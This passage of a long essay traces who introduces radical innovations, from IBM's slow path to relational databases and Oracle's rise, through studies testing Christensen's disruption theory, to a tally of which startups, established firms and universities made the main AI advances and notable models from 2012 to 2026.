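Berkeley's Ingres project was smaller still, with never more than five or six programmers at a time. According to the National Research Council's *The Rise of Relational Databases* (1999), when Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong sought funding for it, two of the military's main sponsors of computing research turned them down because they were already supporting database work elsewhere. The National Science Foundation and three other military agencies then gave modest grants. IBM kept System R's code to itself, but the Berkeley group gave Ingres away, distributing about 1,000 copies worldwide. Stonebraker later co-founded a company to sell it, and former members of the project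 went on to Oracle and other database firms.

The National Research Council concluded that relational databases would have reached the market later without the Berkeley project. The Council was writing a report on the value of government research funding, so it had reason to look for such effects. But the IBM researchers also said that academic interest had made their work more respectable inside the company.

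### Was Oracle first?

Ellison learned of SQL from the System R team's papers. He called Chamberlin to ask for System R's error codes so that his product would match IBM's in every detail. Chamberlin's manager refused because the codes were confidential. Roger Bamford, who joined Oracle in 1984, said the original program looked as if its authors had only a computer and a paper describing the language. The company called its first release Version 2 because it thought nobody would buy Version 1.

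Oracle sold the first commercially available relational database that used SQL. IBM's own history omits the SQL qualification and credits Oracle with the first commercially available relational database. Honeywell's Multics Relational Data Store is usually dated to 1976. Jerry Held, who moved from the Ingres project to the computer maker Tandem, told the Computer History Museum that Tandem also shipped a relational product in 1976. Other participants objected that some of the engineers he named had joined later, and that Tandem did not adopt SQL until the 1980s.

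IBM may also have beaten Oracle to market with a different relational database, Query by Example. Moshé Zloof designed it at another IBM laboratory in New York, and users searched by typing an example of the answer into a picture of a table. IBM sold it directly from the research division, and Zloof counted 120 to 130 customers. According to Jim Gray, one of the System R researchers, IBM was already shipping it before a contest with System R in about 1978. System R won easily on speed. Programmers also could not place Zloof's pictures inside a larger program, as they could with SQL. IBM did not treat Query by Example as an important product, and no product division wanted to develop it further.

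### Why IBM took so long

IMS made IBM a great deal of money, and Haderle recalled that customers who installed it also bought more of IBM's disk storage. When the storage managers noticed this, they paid for more database development. According to the National Research Council, IBM had already declared IMS its only strategic database, which made Codd's campaign for a different one look disloyal.

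The storage money went to a project known for a time as Eagle, which was supposed to replace the inner workings of IMS and handle trees, networks and tables all at once. Bob Jolls, who managed database design at the same laboratory, estimated that 150 to 300 people were programming for it. Its chief designer visited for a day or two each month and held loud meetings, and Jolls thought the project had no overall design. Franco Putzolu, who had come to the laboratory from System R, said that its official view for a long time was that System R did not count. Eagle collapsed in about 1979.

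SQL reached the market through a less important project. IBM had given Jolls the task of replacing a weak database for its smaller mainframes. He based the new one on System R, and he thought he got away with it because Eagle kept everyone else busy. Then his own laboratory left the project out of its budget. Another IBM site, in Endicott, New York, had about 70 programmers idle after the cancellation of an operating system, and it took over the work. The Endicott team translated System R's code, changed little else, and released it as SQL/DS. Meanwhile, Jolls's group drew up a "Plan B" in case Eagle failed, and that plan became DB2.

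Customers had also begun to put pressure on IBM. Sharon Codd, who worked at IBM and married Edgar Codd, described how large companies had bought a query program called NOMAD from a small firm in Connecticut. NOMAD could not use IBM's biggest machines, which had several processors, so Bank of America and an oil company bought large computers from Amdahl, a competitor. IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, learned of the lost sales, heard about relational technology and asked, "Is it ours?" She heard the story from her husband, so it may be embellished. But Haderle dated the episode to 1978 or 1979, when IBM did start to fund a relational product. Ellison does not seem to have prompted IBM to act. Blasgen said that Ellison played no part in the decision on SQL/DS, and the rivals others mentioned were established database companies.

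IBM's doubts about speed had some basis. Haderle estimated that DB2 at first cost about six times as much to run as IMS for the same work, and still about twice as much in 1988. Roger Miller, who also worked on DB2, remembered it costing roughly twice as much at the start. Either difference would matter to a bank processing millions of transactions.

Managers also insisted for years that the new database must run programs written for IMS, the first requirement listed in Pratt & Whitney's report on its trial. The developers got this mostly working, but 3 or 4% of programs' requests to the database would still have failed, and nobody could tell in advance which programs would be affected. The first customers to try it rejected it, and IBM gave up the idea in about 1985.

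IBM put IMS ahead of DB2 even after DB2 was finished. Bohl, by then DB2's product manager, said that the head of her division limited how many customers could have it, because he had one support staff and needed it for a new version of IMS. The marketing staff played DB2 down as a tool for reports and analysis, because they feared customers would put off upgrading IMS while they waited to see how good DB2 was. The developers put most of their effort into transactions anyway, because they thought the product would not survive otherwise.

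The researchers' distance from the product divisions caused further delay. IBM judged its laboratories largely by whether their work became products, but the researchers could not make a division accept their work. When one division inspected System R, it reported 507 defects per thousand lines in Brad Wade's part of the program, against a usual limit of less than one. Many of these "defects" were direct references to parts of the processor by number, which are normal in code that produces machine instructions, as Wade's did.

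Finally, IBM had given the idea away, because its researchers published almost everything until 1979, as Google's later did with the transformer. IBM's 1976 paper included the full grammar of SQL because a referee asked for it. Some IBM managers later thought this had helped imitators, and Putzolu agreed that publishing everything had been a mistake.

Blasgen thought the opposite. Without the papers, he said, "IBM would have ignored it." He had also managed the 801, an IBM project on a simpler and faster kind of processor. Its staff published nothing, and IBM was much harder to persuade to act on it until a competitor, Sun, sold processors of that type. Blasgen had an interest in defending the papers, but he is one of the few people who ran both a published and an unpublished project at the same company. If he is right, secrecy might have stopped Ellison without getting IBM's own product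 out any sooner.

### Who won which market

IBM kept its own customers. Haderle called DB2 on large mainframes a multi-billion success. Software Memories' *20th Century DBMS success and failure*, an article on an industry blog, says that IBM "killed that business" for the independent firms that had sold older kinds of database to mainframe users. Several of those firms had added a relational layer to their old designs, but DB2 still beat them. IMS also survived, and seven of the ten largest financial companies were still running it in the late 2010s.

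Oracle's database ran on much smaller computers than System R, which needed one that filled a room. When Blasgen first saw Oracle's product at a trade show in about 1980, it was running on a machine about the size of a carton of cigarettes, made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading maker of minicomputers. Oracle's first customers included the CIA and military intelligence offices, which wanted to ask unplanned questions of their data.

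Oracle's product was poor by a bank's standards. When Bamford arrived in 1984, its databases lost data so often that customers made a full copy each day and reloaded it after a failure. They put up with this because they used the system to look things up, not to run their daily business. Oracle later rewrote about half of the program so that it could handle transactions.

Oracle wrote the 1983 version of its database in C, a programming language available on many kinds of computer, so it could move the software from one make to another. Customers could then buy whichever hardware was cheapest, and Bamford thought that part of their savings went to Oracle.

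IBM sold software mainly to help it sell hardware, and in the 1970s and 1980s it did not consider supporting other companies' machines. This policy hurt SQL/DS, a database that IBM priced low because it expected to sell huge numbers of a new range of mid-sized computers. Far fewer sold, and because revenue from SQL/DS had to fund its development, IBM had less money to improve it.

IBM then neglected databases on some of its own new machines. When it released a Unix computer in the mid-1980s, it had no database for the machine, and Oracle supplied one. IBM's personal computer group offered to pay for eight people to put DB2 on the PC, but the first two managers of that effort left for Oracle. IBM eventually started again with new teams, and its Unix database came out only in the 1990s, after Oracle had established itself on Unix.

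IBM and Oracle had similar market shares for longer than the popular story suggests. Gartner, a market research firm, estimated that IBM sold about 35% of new database licences in 2001 and Oracle about 32%. IBM had just bought the database business of Informix, another of Oracle's rivals, and the count included older, non-relational products such as IMS. For 2006, Gartner estimated that Oracle had about 47% of all relational database revenue and IBM about 21%. The two estimates measure different things, so the change between them is probably smaller than it looks. Still, Oracle was clearly ahead by 2006, more than 20 years after DB2's launch.

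### How well does it fit Christensen's theory?

Christensen's account fits what happened on small computers. Oracle's product was slow and unreliable by the standards of IBM's best customers, but it was cheap, and it suited departments that had never had a database of their own. It then improved until companies could trust it with their main business. Meanwhile, IBM concentrated its people and money on its largest customers and most profitable products. SQL/DS also gives some support to Christensen's advice about separate units, since a small group developed it while people on the main project were too busy to interfere.

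On mainframes, the relational database was a sustaining innovation, because Bank of America and other large IBM customers already wanted to ask unplanned questions of their data. IBM served them once it had a product. Christensen would expect the established firm to win such a market even if it started late, and IBM did win on mainframes. A cheap database that ran on any manufacturer's computer hurt IBM.

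Arrow's reasoning about cannibalisation helps to explain why IBM left databases for DEC's minicomputers to others. DB2 threatened IMS, but both ran on IBM mainframes, so IBM kept the customer either way. A good IBM database for DEC's machines would have helped customers to leave IBM's hardware altogether. Oracle had no hardware to protect, and each new make of computer gave it another market.

That cannot explain why IBM had no database for its own Unix machine, where offering one would neither have helped rivals sell hardware nor reduced IBM's own hardware sales. The problem there was closer to the one Henderson and Clark describe. IBM was organised around its computers, and each line had its own laboratory and budget. The managers of the Unix machine wanted a database that would help to sell it, and Oracle's did that as well as IBM's could have. Managers responsible for one machine had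 little reason to care who owned the software that ran on all of them.

DEC, which made the computers on which Oracle first succeeded, wrote its own relational database for them. That database used DEC's own query language instead of SQL, and Oracle later acquired it. Ingres, a startup whose database ran on the same machines, also lost to Oracle, although many specialists thought its query language was better than SQL. Held, who had helped to start Ingres, said the company had failed to see IBM's power to set a standard. Oracle had adopted SQL, IBM's language, before IBM was selling it, so each step IBM took towards SQL made Oracle's product look like the safe choice.

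IBM's delay probably mattered less than its refusal to sell software for other companies' computers. Held believed that the long wait for DB2 gave Oracle, Ingres and Tandem time to get started, and Tandem, which like IBM sold to large users, may well have benefited. But an IBM database released in 1977 would still have run only on its own machines, leaving Oracle the same open market on DEC's machines. Oracle's product would perhaps have been easier to sell, because IBM would already have been advertising SQL.

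## Across many industries, who introduces radical innovations?

The disk-drive makers and IBM attracted attention partly because they lost. Leading firms that introduce the next product themselves attract less. Hattori-Seiko already dominated mechanical watches when it sold the first quartz watch with hands in 1969, and General Electric dominated ordinary light bulbs when it introduced the fluorescent lamp in 1938. Chandy and Tellis argue in *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000) that researchers will miss such cases unless they draw a large sample by fixed rules.

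Failed startups are even easier to forget, and there are usually many of them. Suppose 10 established firms and 500 startups try to build a business on a new technology, and each established firm has a 10% chance of success and each startup 1%. On average, one established firm and five startups will succeed. Anyone who looks only at the six winners will think startups are more likely to succeed, although each startup had a tenth of an established firm's chance.

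King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, think that newcomers benefited from outnumbering established firms in at least 30% of 77 examples from Christensen's own books. After the Second World War, for instance, new highways led hundreds of restaurant chains to open along American roadsides. Many older chains, such as Howard Johnson's, did so and survived, but the biggest winners, McDonald's and Burger King, came from the much larger group of new chains.

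By Chandy and Tellis's definition, an established firm introduced the dry photocopier. Haloid, which later renamed itself Xerox, already made photographic copiers when it took up Chester Carlson's process, though it was a medium-sized company that needed help from a research institute and a $120,000 army grant. People usually leave out Haloid's existing copier business and tell the story as an outsider's triumph, because Carlson invented the process and Kodak and other large companies turned it down.

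### Who was first to market?

Chandy and Tellis studied consumer durables and office products. They took the 49 categories that sold more than a million units in 1994 and identified 93 significant innovations in them since 1850. Three academics who had published on innovation gave each one two scores from 1 to 9, one for how much its core technology differed from the previous product's and one for how much more it offered customers. An innovation counted as radical if it averaged at least 5 on both. One of the two researchers and nine assistants spent four years checking the histories, and required at least two independent published sources for each fact. They found reliable information on 64 innovations, of which 53 were radical.

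In this study, the innovator is the first firm to sell the product, regardless of who invented it or later led the market. The firm counts as established if it was selling the previous generation of product at the time. By this measure, established firms introduced 47% of the radical innovations.

The pattern changed over time, however. The published percentages imply that established firms introduced 8 of the 30 radical innovations before the Second World War and 17 of the 23 after it. Large firms, with more than 2,500 employees, introduced 5 of the 30 before the war and 17 of the 23 after it.

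Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons, which they call exploratory. First, many large American companies had split into autonomous divisions by the mid-1950s, so a division with no stake in the old product could develop the new one. Hattori-Seiko had two divisions, each with its own laboratories and factories, that designed competing watches for head office to choose between. These divisions resemble the separate unit that Christensen recommends. Second, products became more complex, which favoured companies with their own research laboratories, such as General Electric.

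The figure for recent decades is imprecise because it is based on only 23 products. If the odds were even, a split as lopsided as 17 to 6 would occur by chance 3 to 4% of the time. The result is probably not due to chance, but the true share for established firms could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to nearly 90%.

The sample also has a selection bias because it includes only categories that were selling well in 1994 and omits radical products that never found a market. If startups launched more of those than established firms did, the study understates how often startups tried and overstates their success rate.

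Chandy and Tellis point out that large firms never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers, so a large firm was far more likely than a small one to introduce a radical product. Comparing individual firms favors large ones, though, since a firm with 2,500 employees has at least 25 times the staff of one that Chandy and Tellis call small. Not all the newcomers were startups. About six of their 28 radical innovations came from firms with more than 2,500 employees.

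### Do inferior technologies topple market leaders?

*Demystifying Disruption*, a 2010 working paper by Sood and Tellis published in Marketing Science in 2011, studies what happened to technologies after their launch. It covers all 36 ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, recorded music and painkillers. It defines a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are two technologies, but large and compact fluorescent lamps are one.

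They avoid the word "disruptive" because they think critics are right that it is circular when it describes both a technology and its effect. Instead, they recorded whether each technology was better or worse at launch than the best existing one on the measure mainstream customers cared about most, such as light per watt for lamps and sharpness of print for printers. They counted a leading firm as toppled when a firm selling the new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the most popular older technology.

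This happened with only 8 of the 36 technologies. Another 12 overtook the older technology in performance without displacing the leading firm, and 16 did neither. The table divides the eight by how good the technology was at launch and who introduced it. The counts follow from the percentages that Sood and Tellis published.

| Technology at launch | Introduced by a newcomer | Introduced by an established firm |
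|---|---|---|
| Worse than the best existing one | 2 of 8 toppled the leader | 3 of 9 toppled the leader |
| Better than the best existing one | 1 of 11 toppled the leader | 2 of 8 toppled the leader |

Two of these results conflict with Christensen's account. Established firms introduced slightly more than half of the technologies that started out worse, whereas he wrote that newcomers had led every disruptive change in disk drives. Technologies from established firms were also more likely than those from newcomers to displace the market leader.

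A third result is much less certain. Sood and Tellis conclude from a statistical model that a technology is less likely to topple the leader if it starts out worse. In the raw counts, however, inferior technologies toppled the leader more often (5 of 17) than superior ones did (3 of 19). The model adjusts for price, firm size and other factors, but it estimates about ten quantities from only eight events, so small changes in the data could reverse the result.

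Newcomers did better with inferior technologies than with superior ones, as Christensen would expect, though the numbers are too small to prove it. Cheaper technologies were also more likely to displace the leader, which fits his account. But only about four of the 36 technologies were cheaper than the dominant one at launch. Most of those that began as inferior also cost more, which is not what Christensen describes.

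The study covers a different kind of change from those Christensen built his theory on. All magnetic disks share one scientific principle, so the data do not include the move from 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives, and would not include discount shops or small steel mills either.

The firm that introduced a technology did not always gain from it. Optel was the first to sell liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became the market leader. Some newcomers were large companies from other industries, such as RCA, which entered the lighting market with the LED in 1971.

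### Do Christensen's own examples fit his theory?

Christensen had argued that case histories would test his theory better than the blunt measures used in statistical studies. King and Baatartogtokh followed that approach. They listed the 77 examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and interviewed about 80 experts on them, mostly academics and writers of industry histories. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview. They then checked each case against four parts of the theory.

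| Part of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 | An example that did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firms were steadily improving their products | 53 | Local butchers before the large meatpackers |
| The improvements went beyond what customers could use | 17 | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Leading firms were able to respond | 47 | Postal services faced with email |
| Leading firms floundered | 48 | Department stores faced with mail-order catalogues |

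Only seven cases, or 9%, fit all four parts of the theory. They included Amazon and Salesforce, which sells business software over the internet. The test favoured the theory because Christensen and his co-author had chosen the examples, and because King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that agreed with the theory when experts on the same case disagreed.

Only 17 cases passed the test of the theory's second part, so no more than 17 could have passed all four tests, which explains much of the low total. King and Baatartogtokh asked whether products had improved faster than "most customers" could absorb, which is stricter than Christensen's argument requires. A low-end foothold requires only that the least demanding customers have more than they want. A new-market foothold doesn't require even that, because its first buyers were not customers before.

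*Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, makes a similar objection. It argues that the theory was never meant to cover firms that were not improving, so it would ignore the second test and drop the 24 cases that failed the first. Baatartogtokh replied that a fair test has to include excess performance, because Christensen treats it as the opening for startups to enter.

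Both are partly right. The study shows that Christensen claimed too much for the examples in his books, but it does not show that his central mechanism is rare. Even without the second test, at most 47 of the 77 cases could pass, because in the other 30 the leading firms could not have responded however well they were managed. American airlines, for example, could not legally compete on price until 1978.

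### The 2015 defence

Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, replied to critics and careless admirers that the theory covers much less than people assume. A disruptive innovation must begin in a low-end or new-market foothold, and Uber began in neither. It started in San Francisco, which already had plenty of taxis, and its first customers were mostly people who already used them. Uber was a sustaining innovation because it offered these customers a better service.

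That makes Uber's success a problem for the theory, which expects such a startup to lose. Christensen and colleagues call Uber an outlier and attribute its success to taxi regulation, which left existing companies little practice at innovating. They write that in the disk-drive industry, only 6% of entrants that attempted a sustaining innovation succeeded.

On this narrower reading, Chandy and Tellis's results don't contradict Christensen. A fluorescent lamp or a compact disc player is a radical improvement for customers the established firm already serves, and he would expect that firm to do well. His prediction also fits Sood and Tellis's study, in which newcomers displaced the leader with only one of their 11 superior technologies.

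The defence narrows the theory, however, because if most radical innovations are sustaining, Christensen's explanation of why leaders fail applies to only a minority of breakthroughs. Christensen and colleagues also say that startups which follow a disruptive path and fail are not evidence against the theory, and they treat a sustaining newcomer that wins as an exception. Excluding these cases leaves little that could count against the theory. They say that studies of many industries have validated it, but studies of single industries are open to the selection bias that Chandy and Tellis set out to avoid.

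### Who makes the most influential inventions?

The evidence is more favorable to startups at the invention stage. *Of Academics and Creative Destruction* (Kolev, Haughey and colleagues, 2022) compared patents granted to startups and established firms from 2000 to 2015 in the regions around 25 leading American research universities. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the number of citations a patent receives is a rough measure of its influence.

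*Start-up Patents Are More Influential Than Patents Filed by Large Incumbent Firms* (Clay, 2022) summarises results showing that a startup's patent received on average 20% more citations than a comparable patent from an established firm in its first five years, 50% more in the next five, and twice as many in years 11 to 15. Startups' patents were also more likely to be among the top 5% for their year and field.

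Startups may have better inventions because of who decides to found them. In Kolev and colleagues' model, an inventor who knows that an idea is unusually good, but cannot convince a large company of it, has a reason to start a firm rather than sell the idea. *Startups Drive Commercialization of High-Impact Innovations* (2023), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, instead gives Arrow's explanation that established firms hold back for fear of cannibalising their existing sales, as Igami found in disk drives.

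Startups can have a higher average without producing most of the important patents. Suppose a startup has 10 patents, one of them highly influential, and a large company has 1,000, 50 of them highly influential. The startup's rate is twice as high, but the company has 50 times as many influential patents. Large companies also patent many small improvements, which lowers their average without making their best work worse.

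In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (2018), Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr fitted a model of economic growth to census and patent data on American firms. They separated research that improves a firm's own products from research meant to win product lines from other firms. As firms grow, the first kind increases somewhat faster than the second, so small firms devote a larger share of their research to winning new product lines. A large firm may still do more of this research in total.

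### What base rate can a reader carry over to AI?

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different stages of innovation. Kolev and colleagues measure the influence of inventions, Chandy and Tellis record which firm sold the first product, and Sood and Tellis track market share. Different firms can lead at each stage, so all three results may be correct.

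A reasonable starting estimate is that an established firm has at least an even chance of launching the first commercial product, and perhaps a three-in-four chance if the period since 1945 is the better guide. About one new technology in five displaced the leading firm, and fewer than half of those came from newcomers. Any particular startup's chance of taking the lead is much lower still, since many usually try.

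These odds are based on products very unlike AI. The products Chandy and Tellis studied are mostly machines that need factories and distributors, and the latest dates from 1998. A software startup needs neither, which should improve its chances. But training a frontier model takes a lot of money and computing power, which should favour rich companies.

It is also unclear which firms count as established in AI. When no earlier product had met the same need, Chandy and Tellis treated the service people had used before as the predecessor. The predecessor of the telephone answering machine, for example, was a human answering service. By that rule, the predecessor of a chatbot might be a search engine, which would make Google the established firm, or a human tutor or assistant, which would make every AI company a newcomer.

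Finally, if AI counts as a single radical innovation, a startup could lead it even if established firms lead three in four such innovations.

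## Who made the main advances in AI from 2012 to 2026?

Studies of lamps, printers and photocopiers can only suggest how AI might turn out. AI now has enough history to check directly, by listing its main advances since 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, and finding who employed the people behind each one.

The table below includes an advance if most leading laboratories later copied it, or if it solved a problem that had stumped specialists for years. Credit goes to the organisation that employed the main authors when they made the result public. The last column names the first product that used the advance and attracted many users or customers.

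| Advance | Date | Organisation | Type at the time | First successful product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs | 2012 | University of Toronto | University | Google's photo search, 2013 |
| ResNet, a design that made it practical to train networks more than 100 layers deep | 2015 | Microsoft | Established firm | No clear first |
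| AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go | 2016 | DeepMind | Laboratory owned by an established firm (Google) | None |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2017 | Google | Established firm | Google Search, 2019 |
| Training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's output steer its training | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Startup and Google-owned laboratory | OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2022 |
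| GPT-3, which showed that one model trained on enough text could do many tasks | 2020 | OpenAI | Startup | OpenAI's paid service for software developers, 2020 |
| Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step | 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | University | Midjourney, a startup, 2022 |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | 2020 | DeepMind | Laboratory owned by an established firm (Google) | None; a free database |
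| ChatGPT, the first chatbot to win a mass audience | 2022 | OpenAI | Startup | ChatGPT itself |
| Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering | 2024 | OpenAI | Startup | OpenAI, in ChatGPT, 2024 |
| Coding agents, which write, run and correct software on their own | 2024 | Cognition, then Anthropic | Startups | Anthropic's Claude Code, 2025 |
| Proofs of famous open problems in mathematics | 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Startups | None yet |

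Startups made five of the twelve advances. Established firms and the laboratories they own made four, universities made two, and OpenAI and DeepMind shared one. Eight of the advances led to a successful product, and startups launched the first such product in six cases and Google in two.

All the entries for established firms date from 2015 to 2020, and every later entry belongs to a startup. Chandy and Tellis found the opposite trend in household and office products, where established firms became the main innovators after the Second World War.

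### Entries that could change the count

ChatGPT is more a product than an invention. It combined the transformer, large-scale training and human feedback, all of which are already in the table. Without ChatGPT, startups and established firms have four advances each.

OpenAI and DeepMind share the credit for training AI with human feedback if the advance is dated to their 2017 experiments, but the credit is OpenAI's alone if it is dated to InstructGPT, which brought the method to language models that customers could use. In the 2017 experiments, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short video clips looked more like one. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory at the time. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, dates InstructGPT to January 2022.

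OpenAI showed the first reasoning models in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a training method along with its R1 model on 20 January 2025, five weeks after the full release of OpenAI's o1. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests, R1 scored 139.7 and o1 scored 142.7. If the credit belongs to whoever shared the method, it goes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is not an ordinary startup, though, because a hedge fund financed it.

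OpenAI may also no longer have been a startup by then. In 2024 it had billions of dollars in revenue from ChatGPT and was still losing money, so it had an older product to protect but no profits from it. The 2026 proofs are even harder to credit to a startup, since Anthropic had become a very large company too.

Those proofs also involve a dispute over credit. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The people who maintain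 Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified the proof the next day.

The result depends as much on which advances are chosen as on how they are classified. The table favours finished systems, which startups are good at building. A list of methods would add attention, the main technique in the transformer (University of Montreal, 2014), and BERT, a language model that researchers everywhere built on (Google, 2018). It would also add DeepMind's 2022 work on how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, and Google's finding the same year that models solve harder problems when they write out their steps.

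| Change to the table | Universities | Established firms and their laboratories | Startups | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Remove ChatGPT | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Date human feedback to InstructGPT | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Treat OpenAI as established from 2023 and Anthropic from 2026 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Treat DeepMind as a startup | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Add the four methods | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

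Startups' share of the list can therefore range from a quarter to two-thirds, so a count of this kind can't settle which sort of firm invents more. The finding about timing is more robust, because even with the four methods added, no company that was already large before the AI boom has an entry after 2022. The list may exaggerate this pattern, since it takes years to see which methods everyone has copied and laboratories now publish much less about how their models work.

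### DeepMind before and after Google

The count depends more on how DeepMind is classified than on any other classification, because its founders built it as a startup but its famous results came after Google bought it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to work towards general AI, and it had almost nothing to sell. In December 2013 its researchers published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. It beat earlier programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

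Google bought DeepMind the next month, after Facebook had also tried to buy it. Newspapers reported prices between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind stayed in London under its founders and kept its own name and research plans, an arrangement close to the separate unit that Christensen recommends.

AlphaGo came two years later. It learned to predict the moves of strong human players, improved by playing against itself, and used what it had learned to choose which lines of play to search. For its first match against a professional, in October 2015, it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. When it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, it ran on AI chips that Google had designed and did not yet sell.

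The protein work started after that match. Biologists had been trying for 50 years to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's first version won an international blind test in 2018, but it was much less accurate than laboratory measurement, so the team redesigned it. In the 2020 test, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, where 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the prize-winning research as "conceived, executed, and funded inside a corporate lab".

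That is true of DeepMind's share, but half of the prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington. AlphaFold also learned from a public archive of protein structures that academic laboratories had spent decades measuring.

DeepMind could be counted as a startup because its founders, its aim and its basic approach of letting neural networks learn by trial and error were all in place before Google bought it. Google had likewise bought a promising young firm in 2013, the small company formed by AlexNet's three authors. If large firms buy the best startups early, a table based on who employed the researchers will credit the buyers with some of the startups' talent.

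The case for crediting Google is that DeepMind's work needed years of funding with no product in sight. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. AlphaFold 2 needed little computing power by the standards of large AI models, so Google's main contribution to it was probably paying salaries and waiting for results. Jumper, who led the project, joined only in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised far larger sums, but only after investors could see a market for language models. It is hard to name anyone else who would have paid for protein research on that scale in 2016.

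Google also had no reason to hold these projects back, because neither playing Go nor predicting protein structures competed with its advertising business. The cannibalisation that worried Arrow therefore did not arise. DeepMind's language models were closer to that business, and Epoch AI lists two of them, Gopher (December 2021) and Chinchilla (March 2022), as unreleased.

The purchase of DeepMind helped create Google's strongest rival. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control AI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

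### Who builds the notable models?

A table of twelve advances depends on a few judgements, so larger counts are a useful check. Most of these counts compare companies with universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share built by universities fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers 173 well-known language and vision models. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 that were the best of their kind, and university teams produced two.

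These figures probably understate how much universities contribute at the invention stage. Liang and colleagues also measured how unusual each paper's combination of references was, as a rough sign of novelty. In 2020 the typical university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the typical industry one. Diffusion models fit this pattern, since university researchers worked out the method and companies trained the large versions that people use.

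The category "industry" combines established firms such as Google with startups such as OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, counts 95 notable models in 2025, 87 of them from industry alone. It also gives separate totals for 20 organisations, which makes it possible to compare the two groups. Epoch AI curates the list of models by hand and includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance.

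| Type | Notable models in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | OpenAI 19, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, DeepSeek 4, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, MiniMax 2 | 43 |
| Established firms | Google 12, Alibaba 11, LG 4, ByteDance 3, Meta 3, Nvidia 2, Ant Group 1, Baidu 1 | 37 |
| Universities and non-profits | Tsinghua 4, Illinois 3, three others 1 each | 10 |

Startups are slightly ahead in the count, but if DeepSeek were counted as an established firm because of its hedge-fund money, established firms would lead by 41 to 39. If OpenAI were counted as one instead, they would lead by 56 to 24. The count also favours companies that release many versions, and a small update can count as much as a new kind of model.

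Among the leading AI developers, established firms built a much smaller share of notable models in 2025 than over 2014 to 2025 as a whole. For the whole period, Stanford HAI counts 191 notable models from Google, including DeepMind's, 86 from Meta, 59 from OpenAI and 42 from Microsoft. Among the 20 organisations that built the most, established firms built 408 and the only two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, built 72. Established firms therefore built about 85% of the companies' models over the period, compared with 46% in 2025. Some of the gap arises because young firms had little time to build up a total. But Meta, second overall, built three models in 2025, and Microsoft, fourth overall, was not among the 20 organisations listed for that year.

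A model can be notable without being the best. Epoch AI's index puts many benchmark results on one scale. The table below adds up how long each developer had the highest-scoring model on that index, from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Models that set a new record | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,020 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 |
| Google | 2 | 39 |

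Google held the record for 3% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16 days in spring 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days later that year. No other established firm held it.

The table exaggerates how far behind Google was, because the margins were often small. When Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, it scored 162.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, with a margin of error of about three points on each score. The index also starts too late to show Google's strongest period. In Epoch AI's other dataset, GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, scores 109, and the InstructGPT model that OpenAI was selling a month later scores 105. These early scores are imprecise, but Google was at least level with OpenAI in a year when Google released none of its best language models.

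### The standing at the end of 2026

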